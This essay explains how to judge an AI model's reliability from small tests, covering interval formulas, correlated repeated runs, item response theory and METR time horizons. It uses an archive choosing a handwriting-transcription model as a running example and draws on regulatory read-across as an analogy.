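For three out of three, $\hat p$ is 1, so the expression under the root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if three pages were enough to know the rate with certainty. For nine out of ten, it runs from 71% to 109%.

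The formula estimates the spread of the results from the results themselves, but a short run of successes doesn't show how often failures occur. The bell curve is also symmetrical, whereas if the true rate is close to 100%, the observed rate can fall far below it but not far above it. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly redraws from the observed results, has the same weakness as the formula, because redrawing from three successes always gives three successes.

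Bowyer and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true rates they knew. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. Intervals from the normal approximation contained it less often than that at every size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Intervals from the beta distribution did well, as did the Wilson interval, which works out the spread for each candidate rate instead of taking it from the observed score. For nine successes out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%.

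They accept the normal approximation on tests with thousands of independent questions. To people who would rather keep using it, they reply that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods take only a line or two of code and do no worse on large tests.

### Repeated runs of one task are not new tasks

When records are hard to find and check, running the model several times on the few already to hand is a poor substitute for testing it on more. Ten records run six times each produce 60 results, but even if all 60 succeed, they aren't enough to support a claim of 95%, because the model tends to get the same result each time it reads the same page.

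METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To see how much we can learn from 60 such results, suppose the model succeeds half the time on each task in the third where its results vary. The tasks then have success rates of 1, 0 and 0.5 in equal proportions, so the average is 0.5.

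1. The variance of a single result, from a randomly chosen task run once, is $0.5 \times (1-0.5) = 0.25$.
2. Part of this comes from differences between tasks. The rates lie 0.5, 0.5 and 0 away from the average, so the variance between tasks is $\tfrac13(0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.167$.
3. The rest comes from the model's inconsistency on the same task. This is zero for the tasks it always passes or always fails, and 0.25 for the others, so the average is $\tfrac13(0 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.083$.
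4. The correlation between two runs of the same task, written $\rho$, is the between-task share of the total: $0.167/0.25 = 0.67$.
5. With $m$ runs per task, the variance of the average score is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if all the results were independent. For six runs this factor, the *design effect*, is $1 + 5 \times 0.67 = 4.33$.
6. Dividing 60 by 4.33 gives about 14.

So the 60 results estimate the success rate about as precisely as 14 independent ones would. The standard error of the score is 13 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for 60 independent results. Running each of the ten tasks once gives ten independent results, and the other 50 runs add the equivalent of only four more. Further runs of the same tasks could add only about one more, because the total can never exceed $10/\rho$, which is 15.

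The answer depends only slightly on the assumption about the third of tasks that vary. If their success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is 0.78 and the 60 results are worth about 12 independent ones. The correlation could also be lower than estimated, because "always" here means six successes in six runs. A task with a true success rate of 90% would pass all six about half the time, and some of the third that looked reliable in METR's data may be tasks like that.

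Direct measurements give similar correlations. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and the median correlation was 0.74. Treating every run as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to tell apart. Even unlimited repeat runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. These runs used a setting that kept the models' randomness fairly low, and repetition would help more at a higher setting.

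The correlation can be much lower for a weak system on hard tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps. It was between 0.63 and 0.77 for GPT-5 with web search, depending on difficulty, and 0.30 for the older GPT-4o on the hardest level, where the model got 6.6% right. They also show that a fixed number of runs is best spread over as many different tasks as possible. In their example, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks run 40 times each. It is still easy to treat repeated runs as independent by mistake. The same paper gives the standard formula for independent results as the error on a score from repeated runs.

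Repeated runs are still needed to measure how consistent a model is, and Zhou and colleagues find that two or three per problem are enough to estimate the correlation. Repetition is much less useful for checking answers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. At that rate, an archivist who asked a model ten times whether a transcription was right would learn no more than from one or two independent opinions.

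### Tasks from the same source

Different tasks can overlap too. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a test that makes many versions of each school arithmetic question by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu compared two ways of choosing 100 problems for a small mathematical model. With one version of each of 100 questions, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. With ten versions of each of ten questions, it varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

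The archive would face this problem if somebody pulled ten volumes and took ten pages from each to save trips to the storeroom. The same formula applies, with pages in place of runs and volumes in place of tasks. If the model's results on pages from the same volume were as correlated as results on Qiu's arithmetic variants, at about 0.74, the 100 pages would give as much information as 13 independent pages. But Qiu also examined 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where the typical correlation within a project was only 0.034. At that level, the 100 pages would give as much information as 77 independent pages.

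You can't tell which figure is nearer the truth by looking at the volumes, but results from earlier models may help. On the programming tasks, Qiu used ten earlier systems to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary, and the prediction was within 3% when the tasks came from at least two projects. Pages drawn at random from the whole archive need no such correction, even if one clerk wrote hundreds of them.

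### What official guidance recommends

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, separates two quantities that a single score can represent. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the questions in a test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the test could have included. Repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as anyone likes, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain when the test has few questions. The archive needs to know generalized accuracy, because it already has good transcriptions of the records it tested.

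Keller and colleagues recommend that testers state which of the two they are estimating. They also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. On data from 22 language models and three standard tests, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, and testers can check some of these against the data.

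The method also separates a model's inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, compares two sets of questions on which the models averaged about 83%. One has word problems about small tables, and the other has logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. By the reasoning above, repeated runs would add less on the tables than on the arguments.

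Governments' AI testing bodies have agreed on more general advice. *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends reporting uncertainty, running several trials per question and, where possible, choosing the number of questions by *power analysis*, which means calculating beforehand how large a test must be to detect a difference of a given size. The document sets no minimum number of questions, which is reasonable because the number needed depends on the size of the difference that matters.

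### How many items it takes to tell two models apart

An archive choosing between two vendors has an easier task, because it only needs to know which model is better. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how well a small selection of questions can identify the better model. Developers use such selections, called micro-benchmarks, to save time and money, and some researchers had suggested that ten well-chosen questions could be enough.

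Yauney and colleagues used the results of hundreds of models on large tests to check whether small subsets of the questions, picked by several methods, ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full test. They counted a subset as reliable for a given gap in accuracy if it got the order right at least 80% of the time. Ten questions drawn at random from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were reliable only when two models were at least 20 percentage points apart. One of the selection methods reduced this gap to 12.5 points and the best reduced it to about three, but the best method used the earlier results of up to 300 other models on the whole test, which an archive with a new set of records would not have.

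With about 250 questions, random selection did roughly as well as the clever selection methods, and gaps of around two points were detectable. Similar models were harder to rank. Among 32 models of the same size, just over half of all pairs scored within five points of each other on a harder version of the test, too close for any 25-question selection to rank reliably. Even with 1,000 questions, about a fifth of the pairs were still too close to rank reliably.

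## Whether solving hard tasks means easier ones will be solved

To generalize from the vendor's three very hard pages to the other 9,997, the archivist has to assume that pages lie on a single scale of difficulty, and that a model able to read one page can also read any easier page. If both assumptions hold, three hard pages are better evidence than three random ones, because success on them implies success on everything easier. Otherwise, success on them is evidence about little besides other very hard pages.

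### The strict scale and the probable one

The strict version of the assumption is a *Guttman scale*, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who described it in the 1940s. If ten pages ordered from easiest to hardest form a Guttman scale, a reader's results must be a run of successes followed by a run of failures. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible sets of results fit this pattern. A reader who succeeds on the hardest page must therefore also succeed on the other nine.

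Real results are seldom so tidy, because people slip on easy questions and sometimes get hard ones right. Educational testers therefore use a probabilistic version, *item response theory* (IRT), in which a higher ability makes success more likely but never certain:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

- $\theta$ is the system's ability.
- $b$ is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
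- $a$ is the *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability overtakes difficulty.
- $e$ is the constant 2.718.

A system whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. With $a = 1$, a system one unit above the task succeeds 73% of the time, and a system four units above it succeeds 98% of the time. As $a$ grows, the curve approaches a step, which corresponds to a Guttman scale. At $a = 0$, difficulty has no effect on the result. So the archivist is assuming that $a$ is large, and also that the scale of difficulty for the model matches the one a palaeographer would use.

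### What a hard success is worth

Suppose $a = 1$, a very hard page has difficulty 4, and a routine page has difficulty 0. Before the demonstration, the archivist thinks the model's ability is probably 0, possibly 2, and just conceivably 4.

| Ability | Belief beforehand | Chance of reading a very hard page | Chance of reading a routine page | Belief after one hard success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
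| 0 | 60% | 2% | 50% | 11% |
| 2 | 30% | 12% | 88% | 37% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | 98% | 52% |

The last column is each prior belief multiplied by the chance of reading the hard page, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. To predict the result on a routine page, the archivist averages the chances in the fourth column, weighted by belief. That gives 0.66 before the demonstration and 0.89 after it. One hard page raises the prediction this much because a model with an ability of 0 would almost never have read it.

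Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the model would get the hard page right for a reason unrelated to ability, such as a leaked answer. The chance of success becomes $0.2 + 0.8P$, which is 21% even for the weakest model. After a success, the archivist should still assign a 46% probability to an ability of 0, and the prediction for a routine page rises only from 0.66 to 0.73.

More hard pages help only if they don't share the same leak. If no leak were possible, three successes on hard pages would raise the prediction to 0.98. But if there is a 20% chance that one handwriting manual in the training data contained all three pages, three successes raise it only to 0.68. That is lower than after a single success, because a model trained on the manual would read three pages perfectly as easily as one, whereas without the leak even a model with an ability of 4 would read all three only one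 time in eight.

### When the hard page is right and the easy one wrong

When $a$ is the same for every task (the Rasch model fixes it at 1), the estimate of ability depends only on how many of a given set of tasks the system got right, not on which ones. An assessor who looks only at the ability score therefore won't notice a jagged profile. If the system reads the hard page and fails on a routine one, the prediction for the next routine page drops from 0.89 to 0.69. The prediction would also be 0.69 if the system had failed on the hard page and read the routine one.

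The profile does show up in the pairs. Take one hard and one routine page and consider only the cases where the model gets exactly one of them right. The ratio between the two possible outcomes is

$$\frac{P(\text{routine right, hard wrong})}{P(\text{hard right, routine wrong})} = e^{\,a(b_{\text{hard}}-b_{\text{routine}})}.$$

Ability cancels out, so the ratio should be the same for strong and weak models. With difficulties of 4 and 0, it is about 55 to 1. If the archivist found a ratio of 4 to 1, the gap in difficulty would be only 1.4 units for the model, however large it looked to the palaeographer. At 1 to 1 there would be no gap, and success on hard pages would be no better evidence than success on routine ones.

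### Whether models find hard what people find hard

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, is the best-known test of this. Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, graded by how difficult people find them. The models tended to do better on tasks people found easy. But even with the larger and more heavily trained models, the researchers found no difficulty level so low that users could count on error-free answers. Those models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models would have avoided the question.

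Those models are now several generations old. Alexander Barry found that language models still occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy, in a March 2026 note for METR on how the organisation's time horizons depend on its statistical choices. He recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The length of task it was predicted to complete 80% of the time almost doubled, to over two hours. So the model failed short tasks often enough to matter, even though it could do some tasks that take people a working day.

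People fail at trivial tasks too. Barry mentions research that puts the rate at between one in 200 and one in 100, so it would be unfair to expect a model never to fail. The archivist should worry about a model that fails on routine pages much more often than that, and success on three hard pages can't rule this out.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how closely human and machine scales of difficulty agree. For six sets of test questions, they used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty only from the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. They then compared these estimates with human-based measures, including school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and answer length.

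The agreement was poor. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation Kordi and colleagues found was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems. The next highest was 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in school arithmetic. Neither correlation held across question sets. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 on the competition problems, and answer length had a correlation of −0.28 on a broad test of academic knowledge, where longer answers went with easier questions.

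I don't think this proves that human difficulty is irrelevant, though. Answer length is hardly a judgement of difficulty. The questions in any one test also cover a limited range of difficulty, which lowers the correlation even if the two scales broadly agree.

The same questions did tend to be hard for different models. Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten groups by estimated difficulty and tested them on models from the Qwen3 family, whose results were not used in the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. An archivist who wants to infer from a model's success on hard pages that it will read easier ones correctly would therefore do better to rank the pages by how often earlier models misread them than by how long a palaeographer took to read them.

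In their main experiment, they trained seven small models on one difficulty group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most in neighbouring groups and helped less as the gap widened, until some models did worse than with no extra training. Other researchers have found that training on hard problems helps with easier ones, so the question is still open. But developers can't assume that a model trained on hard problems will also solve easy ones.

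### Human time as a scale of difficulty

METR's time horizon is the best-known use of a difficulty scale for AI. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as a way to express AI capabilities in terms of human capabilities. The scale measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Then it runs each AI system on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

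$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. This is the IRT formula again, with $\ln h$ as the ability, $\ln t$ as the difficulty and $\beta$ as the discrimination, except that the difficulty is based on measured human times instead of the results of AI systems.

Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon, $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, Barry's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so $\beta$ is roughly 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 66% of four-hour tasks, 91% of fifteen-minute tasks and 98% of one-minute tasks. So even if the scale works as intended, a system that can do half of 12-hour tasks will fail on about one in eleven fifteen-minute tasks. If the archive's routine pages took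 a palaeographer fifteen minutes each and the same curve applied to them, the model would get about 900 of the 10,000 pages wrong.

The size of the archive also doesn't make this a long task. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The archive has a short task to do 10,000 times, so a low failure rate on short tasks is more useful to it than a long time horizon.

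### Too few long tasks

The quality of the longest tasks limits how accurate the curve can be. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of the test, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the 96 longer-format tasks whose human times METR measured. Three quarters of them took people less than 1.3 hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours.

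With so few tasks, the estimates depend heavily on which ones are in the set. When METR changed the set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks were in the range from one to four hours, where the estimates for the leading models then fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to.

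On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. It has since added longer tasks.

Barry's note shows how much the statistical choices matter near the upper end of the test's task lengths. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so it fits failures there badly. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The test had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at that end.

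Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about seven hours. Barry thinks it more likely that a handful of those tasks happened to suit the model than that they contaminated its training data, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Most of these alternatives gave estimates within METR's published confidence intervals, which were already very wide.

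The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's own guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. Correcting for that might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although Barry stresses that this correction is uncertain.

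ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, estimated how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. METR also ignores attempts in which the person failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor does not affect it. But if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, the error would be uneven and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

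### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

All these analyses use human time as the measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) asked how well human time tracks difficulty. They used METR's results for 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of its 228 tasks was for the systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian fitted a spline, a flexible curve, and required only that it never go down.

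For most lengths the curve was close to a straight line, but between two minutes and 30 minutes it was almost flat. Within that range, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the AI. A system whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

The bent curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight one on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from older systems, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the two curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch doesn't justify discarding the recent horizons. But the line may also bend beyond 30 hours, where nobody has tasks to check it. The flat stretch matters for the archive too, because its pages might all take a palaeographer between two and 30 minutes. If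 court records behaved like METR's software tasks, reading time would barely help predict which pages the model would misread.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may in effect show general ability at its tasks, with human time as a convenient label for the axis. If so, the chart could rank systems correctly even where its time horizons are wrong.

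### What the trend shows about a single task

The time a task takes humans can be strongly related to its difficulty for AI across all tasks, but only weakly related among the tasks an assessor cares about. The time METR's tasks take humans varies by a factor of roughly 10,000. Suppose these times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and account for half of the variation in how hard the tasks are for AI. The correlation between human time and difficulty for AI is then $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, which looks strong on a chart.

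If we keep only the tasks that take people between six minutes and an hour, the correlation falls to $\sqrt{1/17}$, or 0.24. This tenfold range is a quarter as wide as the previous one on the logarithmic scale, so human time contributes a sixteenth as much variance, while the other factors that make tasks hard vary as much as before.

If the leftover variation follows a bell curve, the same assumptions give the probability that, of two tasks, the one that takes people longer is also harder for the AI. The probability is 89% when that task takes people a hundred times as long as the other, 73% when it takes ten times as long, and 57% when it takes twice as long. If a demonstration page took the palaeographer an hour and a routine page took six minutes, the routine page would be harder for the model more than a quarter of the time.

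Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, included this leftover variation in the fit by letting each task be harder or easier than its length suggests. The 80% horizon can then mean two things. It can be the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, or the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on randomly chosen tasks, some of which are unusually hard. The second horizon is about a tenth as long as the first, and it is the relevant one for a particular task when we don't know whether its difficulty is typical.

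A horizon curve also can't show why success falls as tasks get longer. Each extra minute of work may be another chance to make a fatal mistake, or longer tasks may be more likely to contain something the system can't do at all. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that very different accounts of what happens inside a task can produce exactly the same curve. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, the risk of a fatal mistake could rise, fall or stay constant as the work goes on.

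When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the same tasks, GPT-5 always passed some and always failed others. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that for a system to have an even chance of succeeding in four runs out of four, a task has to be on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for an even chance of succeeding in a single run. The difference would have been much larger if all the runs of a task had been independent.

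Zhao then tested whether a step stays equally difficult when it becomes part of a longer task. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, he compared a short version of a task with one that had twice as many steps, measuring accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. A model that correctly reads a single line of handwriting may therefore misread the same line on a full page, and a single difficulty rating for the line wouldn't reflect this.

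The scale also changes from one kind of work to another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that AI systems fail at some simple puzzles about space and physical objects that people solve quickly, but can quickly do other things that would take a person extremely long. In January 2026, METR reported that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, partly because the models saw poorly. On one set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Transcribing a court record starts with looking at an image, so the archivist has more reason to be worried by the screen-reading result than reassured by the software one.

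## Arguing from a similar task by judgement

The archivist's other piece of evidence, the newspaper score, may come from thousands of pages, but those pages are printed, and the system may perform differently on handwriting. If many AI systems had taken both tests, the archivist could measure how closely the two sets of results correlate. Usually nobody has collected such results, so an assessor has to judge whether the two tasks are alike in the ways that matter.

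### The form of the argument

Philosophers call this an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its general form: a source resembles a target in certain known ways, the source has some further feature, and so the target plausibly has that feature too. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set such arguments out as a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. The economist John Maynard Keynes had already sorted the contents into known likenesses, known differences, and features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. The archive's table might look like this:

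| | Printed newspapers (source) | Court records (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | Period spelling, local place names, everyday vocabulary | The same |
| Known differences | Separate letters in a few typefaces | Joined letters that vary from clerk to clerk |
| | Most words in full | Many abbreviations |
| Unknown | Many similar pages in the model's training data | Perhaps many, perhaps none |
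| Conclusion | The model transcribes accurately | The model will transcribe accurately |

A similarity between the two columns supports the conclusion only if it is connected to the conclusion, and that connection is between items in the same column. People tend to argue across the table instead, by pointing out how much the columns have in common. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. His argument is weak because he had little idea which of these features life depends on.

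Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an argument from similarity, because an extra likeness can weaken the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some people take as a sign that there could be life on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold also makes life less likely, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

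Hesse wanted the link down the column to be one of cause and effect. This is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He suggested that lightning might also be attracted to metal points, as laboratory electricity was. He was right, although he knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties to the thirteenth. The philosopher Paul Bartha's more recent account asks for two things:

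- There must be a clear connection, in the source, between the known likenesses and the feature in the conclusion. It can be a cause, a strong correlation or, in mathematics, a proof.
- There must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

To meet the first condition, the archivist has to ask why the model reads newspapers well. Perhaps it knows the language of the period well enough to guess a smudged word from the words around it. The shared vocabulary would then matter, because the same guessing should work on court records. Or perhaps it has learned the shapes of printed letters. In that case the shared vocabulary would hardly matter, and because the letter shapes differ, its success with newspapers would not be a reason to expect success with court records.

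The archivist can test this without any court records. A printer could set a mock newspaper page in the right typeface, including some words that nobody could predict from the context. If the model transcribes those words correctly, it can rely on the letter shapes alone. If it replaces them with more likely words, it is relying on its knowledge of the language. Even then, the newspaper score would support only part of the conclusion. Context helps a reader decipher "the said defendant" but helps little with the defendant's surname, and many visitors to an archive are looking for surnames.

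Franklin followed his list of likenesses with the words "Let the experiment be made." Analogies often show that an idea deserves a test without making it probable. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal scheme can sort good analogies from bad ones. An assessor has to know the facts about the particular source and target.

### How chemical regulators check the same inference

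Chemical regulators face this problem with people's health at stake. A European Union law called REACH requires companies to supply information about the hazards of the chemicals they register. Fully testing every substance would use many animals, so the law allows *read-across*, which means predicting a property of one substance from tests on a similar one. The European Chemicals Agency's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) describes how the agency's experts decide whether to accept such a prediction.

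The two substances must have similar chemical structures, and the company must also write down a hypothesis that explains why the shared parts of the structure make the prediction possible and why the differences don't invalidate it. One common hypothesis is that the body turns both substances into the same compound, which causes all of the effect. The experts then check that both substances form the compound and that similar amounts of it reach the same organ. They also check whether anything else in the body, such as unconverted original substance or another breakdown product, could change the result.

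Much of this applies to AI. The archivist could write, "The model uses its knowledge of the language to read newspapers, and that knowledge will also let it read ordinary words in court records." Other people can look for evidence against that claim more easily than against "the two tasks are similar".

ECHA also requires a separate assessment for each property a company wants to predict. A good argument about skin irritation doesn't show whether a substance causes cancer. Similarly, the archivist needs one argument for ordinary words, another for surnames, and another for whether the model puts marginal notes in the right place.

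The experts want to know exactly what the company tested, including impurities. For AI, the equivalent is the model version, prompts and tools. Vendors can change a model without changing its name, so identifying what was tested needs at least as much care as it does with chemicals. The source study must also be good enough that it would have met the legal requirement if done on the target. A newspaper score would fail this condition if the testers ignored small errors that the archive cares about, or if the model had trained on the answers.

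ECHA also checks how the company picked its source. It looks for other similar substances the company could have used and asks whether their results would have changed the prediction. It also asks whether the company used the study that gives the most cause for concern. AI vendors rarely face this check. If the vendor had also tested the model on parish registers and merchants' ledgers but mentioned only the newspapers, the archivist would want to see the other scores.

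The experts score each part of the argument from 1 to 5. They don't average the scores, and in general every part must get at least 3. For the archive, an excellent match in vocabulary therefore can't make up for having no explanation of how the model would handle joined letters.

Tests on several similar substances can make a stronger case than a test on one, especially if the results follow a regular pattern and the target substance falls within it. An archivist could do the same by testing the model on typescript, careful copybook handwriting and hurried private letters. If accuracy fell steadily as the writing became less regular, and the court records fell between the copybooks and the letters in regularity, the prediction would have a much better basis than a test on newspapers alone.

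ECHA attaches special importance to *anchor studies*, which are smaller or simpler tests on the target substance itself. A few court records could serve the same purpose. Suppose the archivist is 70% confident in the hypothesis about language. If it is right, the model should transcribe 95% of records acceptably, and if it is wrong, only 20%. If the model then transcribes one randomly chosen record acceptably, the archivist's confidence should rise to 92%. If it fails, confidence should fall to 13%. A single record can be good evidence for choosing between two explanations that predict very different results, even though it is a poor measure of the success rate. The calculation assumes there is no third explanation, such as one that predicts 60%.

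Other parts of the framework are harder to copy. Toxicologists can measure a compound in the blood, but an assessor has no comparable routine test to show that a model reads print and handwriting by the same internal process. Altering the input, as with the mock newspaper, gives only indirect evidence. Companies can also argue from a worst case, using a source substance they have reason to think is more harmful than the target. An archivist who wants to do the same needs a source task that is harder for the model than the target task, and how hard people find a task is an unreliable guide to that.

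The biggest difference is that read-across is used to spare animals, whereas nobody is hurt when an archive pays a palaeographer to check 59 random court records. The archive therefore has much less justification for relying on similarity alone. Doing so is easier to justify when a direct test would be dangerous or take years.

### How well people judge similarity for AI

Most people who give work to an AI system have no framework and rely on their own sense of which tasks are alike. Vafa and colleagues ran their survey to measure this sense. People saw a model answer one question, then re-estimated its chances on another. The 16,347 questions came from two standard tests, one covering 57 subjects, such as law and mathematics, and the other covering 22 kinds of task that researchers picked because language models did poorly on them.

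Because few random pairs of questions changed people's minds, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and then showed more of those. When the trained model was given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, it correctly identified which had 81% of the time. A simpler method, which used only whether the two questions came from the same task and whether the first answer was right, managed 69%. So people respond to more than the subject of a question. The trained model also predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

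People's judgements can be predictable and still be wrong. People who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that an almost identical puzzle would also be answered correctly. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved the first puzzle and failed the second.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models of that period by how well their results matched people's expectations. For each question, the score is

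$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $b$ is a person's confidence that the model will be right, $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how much misplaced trust matters. They then divide the total by the highest score the model could have got. A value of $\alpha = 1$ represents someone who uses the model whenever they are at least 50% confident in it, and $\alpha = 99$ represents someone who wants to be 99% confident. With the lower threshold, GPT-4 did best of the eight, at 0.569. With the higher one it did worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, did best at 0.392.

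Their evidence that a stronger model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it is weaker than it seems. Dividing by the highest possible score removes most of the credit GPT-4 would otherwise get for making fewer mistakes. At the 99% threshold, the result depends almost entirely on people's confidence about the questions each model got wrong. Judging by the scores, this confidence averaged a little over 60% for all eight models and was only a point or two higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. The confidence figures were also the trained model's predictions on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and nobody in the study delegated real work to an AI. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at anticipating a strong model's mistakes than a weak one's.

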